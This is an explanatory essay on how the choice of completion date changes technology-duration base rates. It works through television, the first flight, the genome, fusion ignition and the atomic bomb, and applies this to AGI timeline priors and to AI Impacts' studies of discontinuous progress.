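# Binary milestones and incremental goals in estimating how long technologies take

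## What a duration base rate is and why the end date matters

A duration base rate is a figure, worked out from past cases, for how long some kind of goal usually takes to reach. Project planners use these figures to check their schedules, energy analysts use them to judge how soon a new kind of power station could matter, and some researchers have used them to put a starting probability on the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). To calculate one, a forecaster subtracts the year work began from the year it succeeded in each past case, then looks at the middle value and the spread.

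Only some goals have a clear year of success. The first atomic bomb went off on 16 July 1945, and nobody disputes the date. Weather forecasts, however, improved over generations, and no one can say when they became good. Lists of past technologies often contain both kinds of goal, and somebody had to choose a date for every goal like weather forecasting.

### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Psychologists call it the outside view when a forecaster starts from the reference class, and the inside view when the forecaster starts from the details of the case, listing the remaining steps and guessing how long each will take.

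In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the experience that led him and Amos Tversky to the distinction. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, what had happened to other teams that started from scratch. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team a little below average. Fox's own guess a few minutes earlier had been optimistic like everyone else's, and he hadn't connected it with what he knew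 about the other teams until Kahneman asked.

Fox's figures were a base rate. Kahneman calls a forecast based only on a base rate a baseline prediction, and he treats it as an anchor for later adjustment. If you know only that a woman lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you should guess higher. The textbook took another eight years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figures a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class puts a forecast in roughly the right range.

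Planners adopted the idea as reference class forecasting. The American Planning Association, quoted in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recommended in 2005 using it alongside traditional methods and said it helps most with non-routine projects. New technologies are among the least routine projects, and intuition does badly there too. According to University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take*, some of the university's energy engineering students guessed that their invention would need eight to ten years to reach 20% of its market. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, timed four ways of generating electricity from invention to a similar 20% mark and found a median of 43 years.

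### Why forecasters tried it on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to forecast using an inside view, which means reasoning from the steps needed to build it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. An inside-view forecaster has to estimate how much computation such programs need, when anyone will be able to afford it, and which research problems stand in the way. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had built a forecast this way, and Davidson thought the approach valuable. But each of these questions requires a difficult judgment call, and a forecaster can also be wrong about which steps are needed.

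So he asked what probability someone who knew much less should give to AGI by some later year. This hypothetical person went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually treated as the start of AI as a field. Once a year they learn how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that this approach assumes we know almost nothing about the details of AI development. With so little information, the record of other ambitious projects becomes a large part of the evidence.

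Davidson used four reference classes. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build, for which he listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the growth of AI research, his central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible on other inputs. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the work, he says that these numbers depend on "highly subjective judgement calls" and leave out how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving. What AI systems have done since 2021 is a reason to revise this starting estimate, perhaps by a lot, but the reference classes can't be used to work out how much.

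People who agree on every case in a reference class can still compute very different base rates, because they also have to decide when each case ended. The usual complaint about this kind of reasoning concerns the choice of class. Two people can both appeal to the outside view, pick different sets of past cases and reach opposite conclusions. LessWrong's *Inside/outside view* says there is then no resolution except "I'm taking my reference class and going home!" Davidson's response was to use several classes and weigh them, which is sensible but doesn't settle when each case ended.

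### Durations and end dates

A project's duration runs from its start date, when people first seriously pursued the goal, to its end date, when the goal counts as achieved. The end date is more open to argument for some goals than for others.

A binary milestone is a goal that people have either achieved or not, with a completion date that informed observers agree on. The first crewed moon landing, on 20 July 1969, is an example. An incremental goal, such as accurate weather forecasting, is one that people approach by degrees, with no completion date until someone sets a threshold. The threshold is the level of performance or use at which people declare the goal achieved, such as next-day rain forecasts that are right nine times in ten. An end-date rule specifies when a goal counts as achieved, such as "stop the clock when the first unit goes on sale".

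An end-date rule may refer to a threshold or to an event. The rule's wording hardly matters for a binary milestone, since every sensible version gives the same day. For an incremental goal, the end date depends entirely on the rule, and two reasonable people can write rules that give dates decades apart.

Even in a clear case, a slight change in the goal can change the answer. Kahneman asked his team when they would submit a finished draft, which is close to a binary milestone, and they submitted it eight years later. Had he asked when Israeli pupils would be learning from the book, the answer would have been never, because the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by the time the team finished, and nobody used it.

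### One technology, three durations

How long television took to develop depends on which milestone counts as the end. Alan Archibald Campbell Swinton proposed an electronic television system in 1908. According to the dates that Gross and colleagues collected, Boris Rosing used a cathode-ray tube as a display in 1912, and the DuMont company sold the first all-electronic sets to the American public in 1938. Television came into widespread use in the United States in 1956. Counting from the 1908 proposal, the duration is 4 years to Rosing's display, 30 years to the first sales, or 48 years to widespread use.

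| End-date rule | End date | Years from the 1908 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First working cathode-ray display | 1912 | 4 |
| First all-electronic set on sale in the US | 1938 | 30 |
| Widespread use in the US | 1956 | 48 |

The history of television is the same in every row, so the twelvefold difference between the shortest and longest durations comes entirely from the rule. Each rule also has some merit. Someone who wants to know whether a technology is possible cares about 1912, and someone who wants to know when it will affect ordinary households cares about 1956.

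The 1956 date also shows how much an end date can depend on the rule used to define it. Gross and colleagues count a product as widespread once the number in use reaches 20% of its eventual peak. American cathode-ray sets peaked at 215 to 219 million in the mid-1990s. A fifth of that is 43 or 44 million, and Americans had about 43 million sets in 1956. The rule is reasonable, but nobody could have applied it in 1956 because the peak was still four decades away.

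These differences carry through to forecasts. In Davidson's model each year of effort is a trial with an unknown chance of success, and the forecaster begins by choosing a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year achieves the goal. If that chance is 1/N, then after k failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + k). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives the chance of success within the first n years:

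n / (N + n − 1)

This equals one half when n is N − 1, so a median duration of 30 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/31. Suppose a forecaster treats television as the typical case for a new project. The project's chance of success within its first decade is 71% if television took 4 years, 25% if it took 30, and 17% if it took 48.

The gap narrows as failed years accumulate, because they come to outweigh the starting figure. Davidson counted 64 failed years for AGI by the end of 2020. With that record, the three television durations imply a chance of between about 12% and 19% that AGI is developed in the following 16 years. So the end date matters more for young projects than for old ones, at least while the disputed durations are short compared with the years already spent.

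The choice of end date can change which of two technologies appears to have developed faster, as well as how long each took. Gross and colleagues date the compact fluorescent light bulb to 1976 and its arrival on the British market to 1981, five years later. The video cassette recorder took 19 years over the same stage, from 1956 to 1975. But the recorder needed only eight more years to reach widespread use in Britain, while the light bulb needed 27. Measured to widespread use, the recorder was therefore faster, at 27 years against 32. These cases suggest that a forecaster can't simply add a standard number of years to the date of first sale to estimate when a technology will be widely used.

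Across all 13 technologies in the same sample, the median time from invention to market was 18 years, and from invention to widespread use it was 32 years. The sample is small, and one of the 13, the LED light, had not yet met the definition of widespread use, but there is little doubt that the later end date gives a longer duration. Gross and colleagues found no agreed definition of widespread use among researchers who study how technologies spread, and they suggest this is one reason published timescales disagree.

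The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, complains that people arguing publicly about AI and robotics also jump between time scales and end up with "outrageously wrong" predictions. He separates, among others, the years it takes to get an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, the years from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and the decades it takes to reshape an economy. His example of slow adoption is the self-driving car. In 1987 Brooks sat through a talk that showed one running on a freeway outside Munich. In the summer of 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco, which he calls tiny next to the number of cars in the city. The self-driving car was finished by 1987 if the end date is the first demonstration, but a rule that requires widespread use would count it as unfinished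 39 years later and leave it off a list of completed technologies.

### Two questions about the comparison with AI

A list that used one end-date rule throughout would at least measure the same thing for every entry. Lists of great technologies rarely do this because their entries differ so much. A moon landing has a clear end date, but whoever compiles the list has to choose one for television. How does mixing these two kinds of goal affect the median, the spread and the forecasts based on them?

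It is also unclear whether sharply dated inventions are good comparisons for AI. Each year, Davidson's isolated forecaster learns the "binary fact" that AGI does not exist yet, which assumes that AGI either has arrived or hasn't. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, accepted this assumption for the sake of the model but noted that an outcome might instead have "some degree of AGI-ness". If AI abilities mostly grow by degrees, television may be a better comparison than the atomic bomb.

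Start dates can also be disputed, and a list of durations that omits failed and unfinished projects will make success look faster and more likely than it was. This section sets those problems aside and focuses on the end date.

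## Deciding whether a goal has a natural completion date

It is easy to classify the atomic bomb as a binary milestone and weather forecasting as an incremental goal. The first flight, the human genome and fusion are harder to classify because their famous dates are less definite than they look. Three tests help decide whether a goal has a natural completion date.

The threshold test is whether the thing itself starts to behave differently at some point, regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Water does this at its boiling point. Nothing happens to a car at 100 kilometres per hour, and people who measure in miles would have picked a different number.

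A goal passes the agreement test if informed observers, working separately, would name the same year for its completion. They have to work separately because people who have read the same encyclopedia will agree for that reason alone. A careful forecaster would write the goal down in one sentence, send it to several specialists and collect their answers before any of them saw the others'. An easier way is to compare published histories, preferably from different countries and from institutions with no stake in the answer.

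The movement test measures how far the date moves when the forecaster varies the criteria for success within reason. The forecaster lists several definitions of success that a sensible person could have defended before anyone succeeded, finds the date each was met, and subtracts the earliest from the latest. "Within reason" excludes definitions that people had already met when the work began and definitions that describe a different project. For an aeroplane project in 1900, this rules out counting a balloon flight as success or requiring a passenger service to New York. The forecaster also has to compare the result with the length of the project, because three years is a small error in an effort that took a century but a very large one in an effort that took six years.

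### The first detonation

The United States Army set off the first nuclear explosion at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945. The event can be dated this precisely because of how a chain reaction works.

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, escape through the surface of the metal, or disappear into a nucleus without splitting it. The multiplication factor, written k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A lump of metal that starts with N₀ neutrons has, after n generations,

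N₀ × kⁿ

Suppose a nuclear chain reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each generation has on average k times as many as the one before. If k is 0.99, the expected number after 1,000 generations is 0.04, so the reaction has almost certainly died out. If k is 1.01, the expected number is about 21 million. When k is exactly 1, the population holds steady, which engineers call criticality. Repeated multiplication changes from shrinking to growing at 1, so physicists in any country, using any units, would find the boundary in the same place.

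A bomb needs k to get well above 1 very quickly. Under 1% of the neutrons from fission come out late, as the fragments of the split nuclei decay. Reactors depend on these late neutrons because they slow the reaction enough for operators to control it. A bomb blows itself apart long before they appear, so its k has to exceed 1 on the immediate neutrons alone. If k were 2, a single neutron would lead to about as many fissions within 81 generations as there are atoms in a kilogram of plutonium, and in a bomb those generations take less than a millionth of a second.

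A natural threshold gives a completion date only for a goal defined by that threshold. In December 1942, the multiplication factor in Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago passed 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. That dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction, but not the first nuclear explosion, which came in 1945.

For the explosion, every test gives a clear answer. A bomb's yield is a matter of degree, and a badly made bomb can blow apart early and release only a fraction of its energy. But the 1945 test released the energy of about 25,000 tons of TNT, and no smaller nuclear explosion came before it. A rule that required one ton, or a thousand, or twenty thousand would give the same morning. A rule that required use in war would move the date by three weeks. (How far the bomb exceeded earlier explosives is a separate matter, and the date doesn't depend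 on it.)

### First flight

The usual date for the first flight is 17 December 1903, when Orville and Wilbur Wright flew four times near Kill Devil Hills, North Carolina. Orville went first and covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, according to Wright State University Libraries (2017). Wilbur made the last flight, 852 feet in 59 seconds. The National Park Service's *1903-The First Flight* gives the headwind as 27 miles per hour and Orville's speed through the air as 34, so he flew through about 600 feet of air while moving 120 feet over the ground.

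Flight also has a natural boundary, since a machine leaves the ground when its lift exceeds its weight. But other inventors had crossed it before the Wrights. The Park Service credits the Wrights with going beyond the "powered hops and glides" of their predecessors, and even a hop shows that lift has exceeded weight. The Wrights were first under a description that historians generally accept: powered, controlled, sustained, heavier-than-air flight. The date depends on all four parts of that description.

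| What counts as the first flight | First case | Years from 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Any ascent with people aboard | Montgolfier balloon, 1783 | −120 |
| Powered and steerable, but lighter than air | Henri Giffard's steam airship, 1852 | −51 |
| Heavier than air and carrying a person, but unpowered | George Cayley's glider, 1853 | −50 |
| Powered and heavier than air, but only a hop | Clément Ader, 1890 | −13 |
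| Powered and heavier than air, but with nobody aboard | Samuel Langley's model, 1896 | −7 |
| Powered, controlled, sustained, heavier than air, with a pilot | Wright brothers, 1903 | 0 |
| The same, for at least one minute | Wright brothers, 1904 | +1 |
| The same, circling until the fuel runs out | Wright brothers, 1905 | +2 |
| The same as 1903, but before official observers and taking off on wheels | Alberto Santos-Dumont, 1906 | +3 |

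The Wrights held themselves to a strict version of this description. On 14 December, three days before the famous flights, Wilbur took off from a track laid down a slope of almost nine degrees. Orville Wright's diary for December 1903 records a flight of 105 feet in three and a half seconds, nearly the distance Orville covered on the 17th. Marvin Kranz, a former historical specialist at the Library of Congress, gives the distance as 112 feet and writes that the brothers did not consider it a true flight. In their telegram home on the 17th, they specified that they had "started from level with engine power alone".

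"Sustained" is the hardest of the four words to define. A rule that required a full minute in the air would have excluded all four flights of 1903, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds, and moved the date to 1904, when the brothers' second machine stayed up for as long as five minutes. According to *Practical Flying Machine*, a history of the brothers' work, Wilbur flew 30 circuits of a field in Ohio on 5 October 1905, covering more than 24 miles in 39 minutes, and landed only because he had run out of fuel. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission calls the 1905 aircraft the world's first practical airplane. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *#224 Wright Flyer III* describes it as the first "capable of sustained, maneuverable flight", so by its wording the 1903 flights did not qualify.

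Other claimants have had supporters too. Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, twice tried to launch a full-sized machine with a pilot aboard in the autumn of 1903, and both times it fell into the Potomac River. The Smithsonian nevertheless presented it for years as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a person, and gave up the claim only in 1942. This bitter quarrel hardly matters to a forecaster, because Langley's last attempt was on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew, and a base rate would be the same whoever deserved the credit.

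Accepting Santos-Dumont's claim would move the date of the first flight to 1906. Brazilian schools teach that he invented the aeroplane, based on flights of 60 and 220 metres that he made in France that year. His supporters point out that he took off on wheels in front of official observers, while the Wrights had used a launching rail and a strong headwind, with only a few local people watching. These are reasonable criteria for a first flight, though the Wrights had flown much farther the year before. The claim for Gustave Whitehead, whom the Connecticut legislature recognised in 2013, rests on a disputed account of a flight in 1901, and defining "first flight" more precisely can't settle what happened.

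The movement test therefore gives a range of three years, from 1903 to 1906. The balloon and the airship don't count because they already existed when people set out to build aeroplanes. Ader's hop is harder to exclude, since his machine was powered, carried a pilot and was heavier than air, and including it would stretch the range to 16 years. But he couldn't control the machine, and control was the problem the Wrights spent years on. Counting from 1799, when George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings, gives 104 years to the Wrights' flight and 107 to Santos-Dumont's. The date of first flight is a convention, but using another reasonable one would barely change a base rate.

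### The human genome

Scientists have announced three times that they had finished, or nearly finished, sequencing the human genome. A genome is the full sequence of about three billion DNA letters in one set of human chromosomes. The repeated announcements are surprising because the goal should do well on the threshold test, since a team has finished once it has read every letter.

In June 2000 the publicly funded Human Genome Project and its commercial rival Celera announced a working draft at the White House. In April 2003 the public project declared its sequence complete, by a standard that covered about 99% of the regions containing genes. *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* reported the first end-to-end sequence of any human chromosome in 2020. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, published by the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium in 2022, states that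 the reference sequence had been missing 8% of the genome.

Most of the missing DNA was repetitive. Older methods read DNA in short pieces, and a computer can't tell where a short piece belongs if the same sequence occurs thousands of times. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* describes how the consortium, founded in 2019, solved this problem. The consortium used newer machines that read more than 100,000 letters at a time, and it chose a cell line whose two copies of each chromosome are nearly identical, so it didn't have to work out which copy a piece came from.

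The Human Genome Project began in 1990, so the three announcements, in 2000, 2003 and 2022, give durations of 10, 13 and 32 years. The work went quickly by the 2003 standard, but if the goal was to sequence every letter, the last 8% took 19 years, compared with 13 for the first 92%.

Even the sequence published in 2022 wasn't quite complete. It had no Y chromosome, which the consortium finished in 2023, and *A draft human pangenome reference* notes that some of its stretches of repeated DNA still needed work. It was also only one genome, and genomes differ between people. A later effort to assemble the genomes of 65 people completed 39% of the chromosomes from end to end, according to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*.

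A chain reaction behaves differently once k passes 1, so the people running it can't miss the change. Sequencing the human genome also has a definite end, but nothing changes abruptly when a team reads the last letter. The parts that most biologists wanted were available long before then, so it made sense to announce success early. The result of the agreement test therefore depends on when geneticists are asked. In 2010 most would probably have given 2003 as the completion date. Today a geneticist could have a good reason to give either 2003 or 2022.

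### Fusion ignition

Fusion does have a tipping point. The trouble is that the official definition of success refers to something else.

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder a few millimetres wide. The cylinder turns the light into X-rays, which crush a small capsule of heavy hydrogen until some of the nuclei fuse. Each fusion produces a neutron, which usually escapes, and an alpha particle, which carries a fifth of the energy and can heat the fuel around it. If this heating exceeds the energy lost, the fuel gets hotter, more nuclei fuse, and the burn spreads outward into the colder fuel. Physicists call the conditions for this the Lawson criterion.

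An experiment at the facility passed the Lawson criterion on 8 August 2021, but the laboratory did not claim ignition. A National Academy of Sciences review had defined ignition in 1997 as getting at least as much energy from fusion as the laser delivers, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* (2021). The August shot released 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Michael Campbell, who ran a rival laser laboratory, said that ignition had been reached by most scientific measures, and Stephen Bodner, a longtime critic of the facility, said it was close enough for him.

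The laboratory met the academy's definition on 5 December 2022, when a shot released 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues (2024), in *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*, report this as a gain of 1.5, meaning the energy released divided by the energy put in. They also report much larger gains for the same shot, counting as input only the part of the laser's energy that reached the capsule, or the small part of that which reached the fuel. The gain would be much lower if the input were the electricity needed to fire the laser, which Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) puts at about 300 megajoules.

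| Where the accounting starts | Energy put in, 2022 shot | Gain, 2022 shot | Year the gain first passed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the fuel | about 18 kilojoules | 173 | 2013 |
| Energy reaching the capsule | about 250 kilojoules | 12 | 2021 |
| Laser light reaching the target | 2.05 megajoules | 1.5 | 2022 |
| Electricity from the grid | about 300 megajoules | 0.01 | not yet |

The 2013 date comes from *Fuel gain exceeding unity in an inertially confined fusion implosion*, in which Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues (2014) reported getting up to twice as much energy out of the fuel as had gone into it. The milestone in the last row is still a long way off. In April 2025 the facility released a record 8.6 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026), about 3% of the electricity used for a shot. The laboratory is planning a stronger laser that could yield more than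 30 megajoules, but 30 megajoules would still be only about a tenth of that electricity.

The answer depends heavily on how the forecaster words the goal. If the goal is "more energy out than in", the date can be 2013, 2021, 2022 or some year that hasn't come yet. If the goal is "ignition", only 2021 and 2022 remain, because Hurricane and colleagues wrote that ignition was still to come after their 2013 result. Recent technical papers, such as *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) and Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), tend to give both dates and explain what each one means.

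A physicist could reasonably argue that 2021 is the real date, because self-heating is a fact of nature and the academy's ratio is a committee's rule. The laser's inefficiency doesn't affect whether the fuel burns by itself. But the natural boundary is less sharp than k = 1. The fuel flies apart almost at once, and even the 2022 shot burned only about 4% of it, so physicists have to decide how much self-heating is enough in the time available. Wurzel and Hsu set the cut-off where the energy that alpha particles have added to the hot centre by peak burn is 1.4 times the energy the centre then holds. Researchers also disagree about whether the 2021 shot ignited. *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022) argues that it did not, and criticises the academy for defining breakeven and calling it ignition. The laboratory's repeats of the shot produced roughly two to five times less energy.

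A convention that people fix in advance can give almost as firm a date as a boundary in nature. The reviewers wrote down the academy's rule 12 years before the facility opened, and anyone could check it by dividing one measured number by another. The laboratory kept to the rule in 2021 despite strong reasons to claim success.

### A scale from natural thresholds to no agreed date

The tests don't always agree. The genome has a natural end point, but its completion date varies by 22 years depending on the definition, while the date of first flight varies by only three even though it has no useful natural boundary. Where the tests conflict, the movement test should count most, because it measures how much the choice of definition can change the duration. The threshold test mainly helps explain why a date is stable and judge whether it is likely to stay that way.

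Goals fall along a scale. Goals with a natural threshold are at one end, because the threshold fixes the date regardless of who assesses it. Goals with an agreed convention are in the middle. People had to choose a definition for these, but most chose the same one, or definitions that give nearly the same year. Goals with no agreed date are at the other end.

| Goal | Range of reasonable dates | Place on the scale |
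|---|---|---|
| First nuclear explosion | 1945 | Natural threshold |
| Fusion ignition | 2021 to 2022 | Agreed convention, close to a natural threshold |
| First flight | 1903 to 1906 | Agreed convention |
| Sequencing the human genome | 2000 to 2022 | Between an agreed convention and no agreed date |
| More energy from fusion than goes in | 2013 to not yet | No agreed date |

The two fusion goals come from the same laser and the same experiments, but they are far apart in the table because specialists agreed on a definition for one beforehand, while the other leaves open how to count the energy. Machine translation and the cure for cancer also belong near the bottom of the table.

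A forecaster can treat anything in the top three rows as a binary milestone, since informed observers agree on the date closely enough for the arithmetic. The bottom row is an incremental goal. The genome could be classed as either, so it is more honest to split it into narrower goals that have clear dates, such as "a working draft" (2000) and "a sequence without gaps, apart from the Y chromosome" (2022). The forecaster then has to decide which of these resembles the thing being forecast. A forecaster who lists only "human genome, 2003" has made that decision without telling the reader.

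## Checking whether a dated event was also a jump in performance

A goal can have an exact completion date even if performance hardly improved on that date. On the day of the first flight, Orville Wright's aeroplane had an airspeed of 34 miles per hour, slower than an express train, and couldn't take anyone anywhere useful. Performance can also jump without completing a goal that many people had been pursuing. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but few people had been waiting for a ship that size, and nobody treats 1858 as the year a long-sought goal was reached.

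A forecaster therefore has to check the date and the jump separately. Checking for a jump requires a measure of performance, records of it from before the event, and a way to express how far the event departed from those records. Researchers call a sudden jump in a measured trend a discontinuity and express its size in years of earlier progress.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for discontinuities in the history of technology to get a starting estimate of how likely one is in AI. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they found about ninety candidates. For each one they pursued, they looked for measures the invention should have affected. A new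 cotton gin, for example, might raise the weight of cotton a worker can clean in a day, or lower the cost of cleaning it. The researchers often chose whichever measure had usable records.

They then worked out the average rate of progress before the event and calculated:

discontinuity = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last record

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once has a discontinuity of zero. For trends that grow by a steady percentage, the researchers made the same calculation with doublings instead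 of units.

They recorded every jump of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly broke with an established trend. They didn't count a jump as robust if the earlier trend was just a line drawn through three or four scattered points, because a new record can easily fall far from such a line.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, since one event can affect several measures. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a German long-range gun of 1918, the first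 non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

### The atomic bomb's power and price

The atomic bomb was a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, which engineers measure as the kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder, dated to the year 800, had a value of about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the bomb, dates from 1942 and had a value of 1.85. Between those dates, power doubled about every 605 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, had a value of about 4,500, which is 2,432 times the 1942 figure, or 11.25 doublings. Multiplying 11.25 by 605 and subtracting the three years that had passed since 1942 gives a jump of about 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on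 historic trends in explosives* rounds to seven thousand. The true jump was slightly bigger, because the calculation used the weight of the whole bomb for Fat Man but only the weight of the explosive for the older cases.

Chemists could never have matched the bomb, so the figure of 7,000 years does not mean that they would have done so by about the year 8750. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules. Compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical store on the list, holds 142, about 31 times as much. Tritium, the poorest nuclear one, holds more than 580,000, and nothing on the list falls between the two. The figure of 7,000 years measures only how badly the old trend failed.

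The atomic bomb has a sharp date because a chain reaction either grows or dies out. Its jump in power was so large for a different reason, which is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons sometimes confuse the two. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that the usual analogy is to a single pile of uranium going quickly from inert to highly reactive, which is unrelated to the improvement from one generation of weapons to the next.

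The chain reaction may still have contributed to the jump. Grace argues that the first nuclear weapon couldn't have been feeble, because a bomb with too little material doesn't explode at all. A reader replied that weak nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

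The comparison looks very different when the measure is cost. AI Impacts estimated the price of an amount of explosive equivalent to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 |
| TNT | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, with development costs shared among the first nine | $111,000 |

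On these figures, the bomb was not better value than TNT, but the evidence is thin. The cost of building one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The price of TNT comes from congressional hearings held more than two decades earlier and covers only the explosive, not the casing or the fuse. AI Impacts had no long series of prices, so it couldn't calculate a discontinuity and concluded only that there was no clear jump.

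The comparison also leaves out the cost of delivery. A B-29 bomber could carry at most about ten tons of bombs, so dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken about 2,000 flights. Counting the aircraft, fuel and crews would make the atomic bomb look considerably better value, because of the jump in power per kilogram.

### Flight and the telegraph

The first flight has a firm date, but AI Impacts' method can't show whether it was a jump in airspeed, because the method needs at least two earlier records and the airspeed series begins with the Wrights. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports only one jump between 1903 and 1976 that put the record more than ten years ahead of the trend. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put it 19 years ahead. Until then the record had risen by an average of 16 miles per hour each year.

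The number of jumps in the altitude record depends on what counts as reaching a new height. For any man-made object, AI Impacts found six jumps of more than ten years ahead of the trend, set by balloons, a gun, rockets and some pellets fired into space. AI Impacts (2022) later restricted the measure to people and found only one such jump since 1800, Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, which was 23 years ahead. Apollo 8, which took the first crew to the Moon in December 1968, was only five years ahead. The first crewed landing, seven months later, has a firm date but barely changed the height record.

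Aviation did produce a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ocean liners had held the record for decades, and the fastest averaged about 26 knots in 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber at 106 knots, a jump that AI Impacts puts at 351 years. Yet aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. The Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the fastest liner of 1909, but aeroplanes improved for another 16 years before one could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes, rather than only Atlantic crossings, could have seen the jump coming.

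The size of the telegraph's jump also depends on the measure. Before the first transatlantic cable, messages had to go by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the 1858 cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, and its 1866 replacement a further 1,335 years ahead. But the first cable, which failed within weeks, took more than 16 hours to transmit Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

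Engineers often measure a communication system by multiplying the information it carries per second by the distance it covers. On this measure, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. In 2023 the group added a note that the page contained uncorrected errors, though it thought this conclusion would probably still hold once they were corrected.

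| Dated event | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Information per second × distance | Under 10 years |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing for passengers | 351 years |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Airspeed record | Under 10 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 years |
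| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per dollar | No clear jump |

### How far to trust the figures

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust jump. That isn't a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps when they chose the trends. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its results as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looked at a different sample of 50 technologies and found 12 that seemed to involve big discontinuities. He guessed that closer study would confirm a third of them as large and robust, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%. Someone replying to him found this reasonable but thought it might still be too high. His estimate uses much less data per case, but it is probably the better guide to an invention that wasn't chosen for being sudden.

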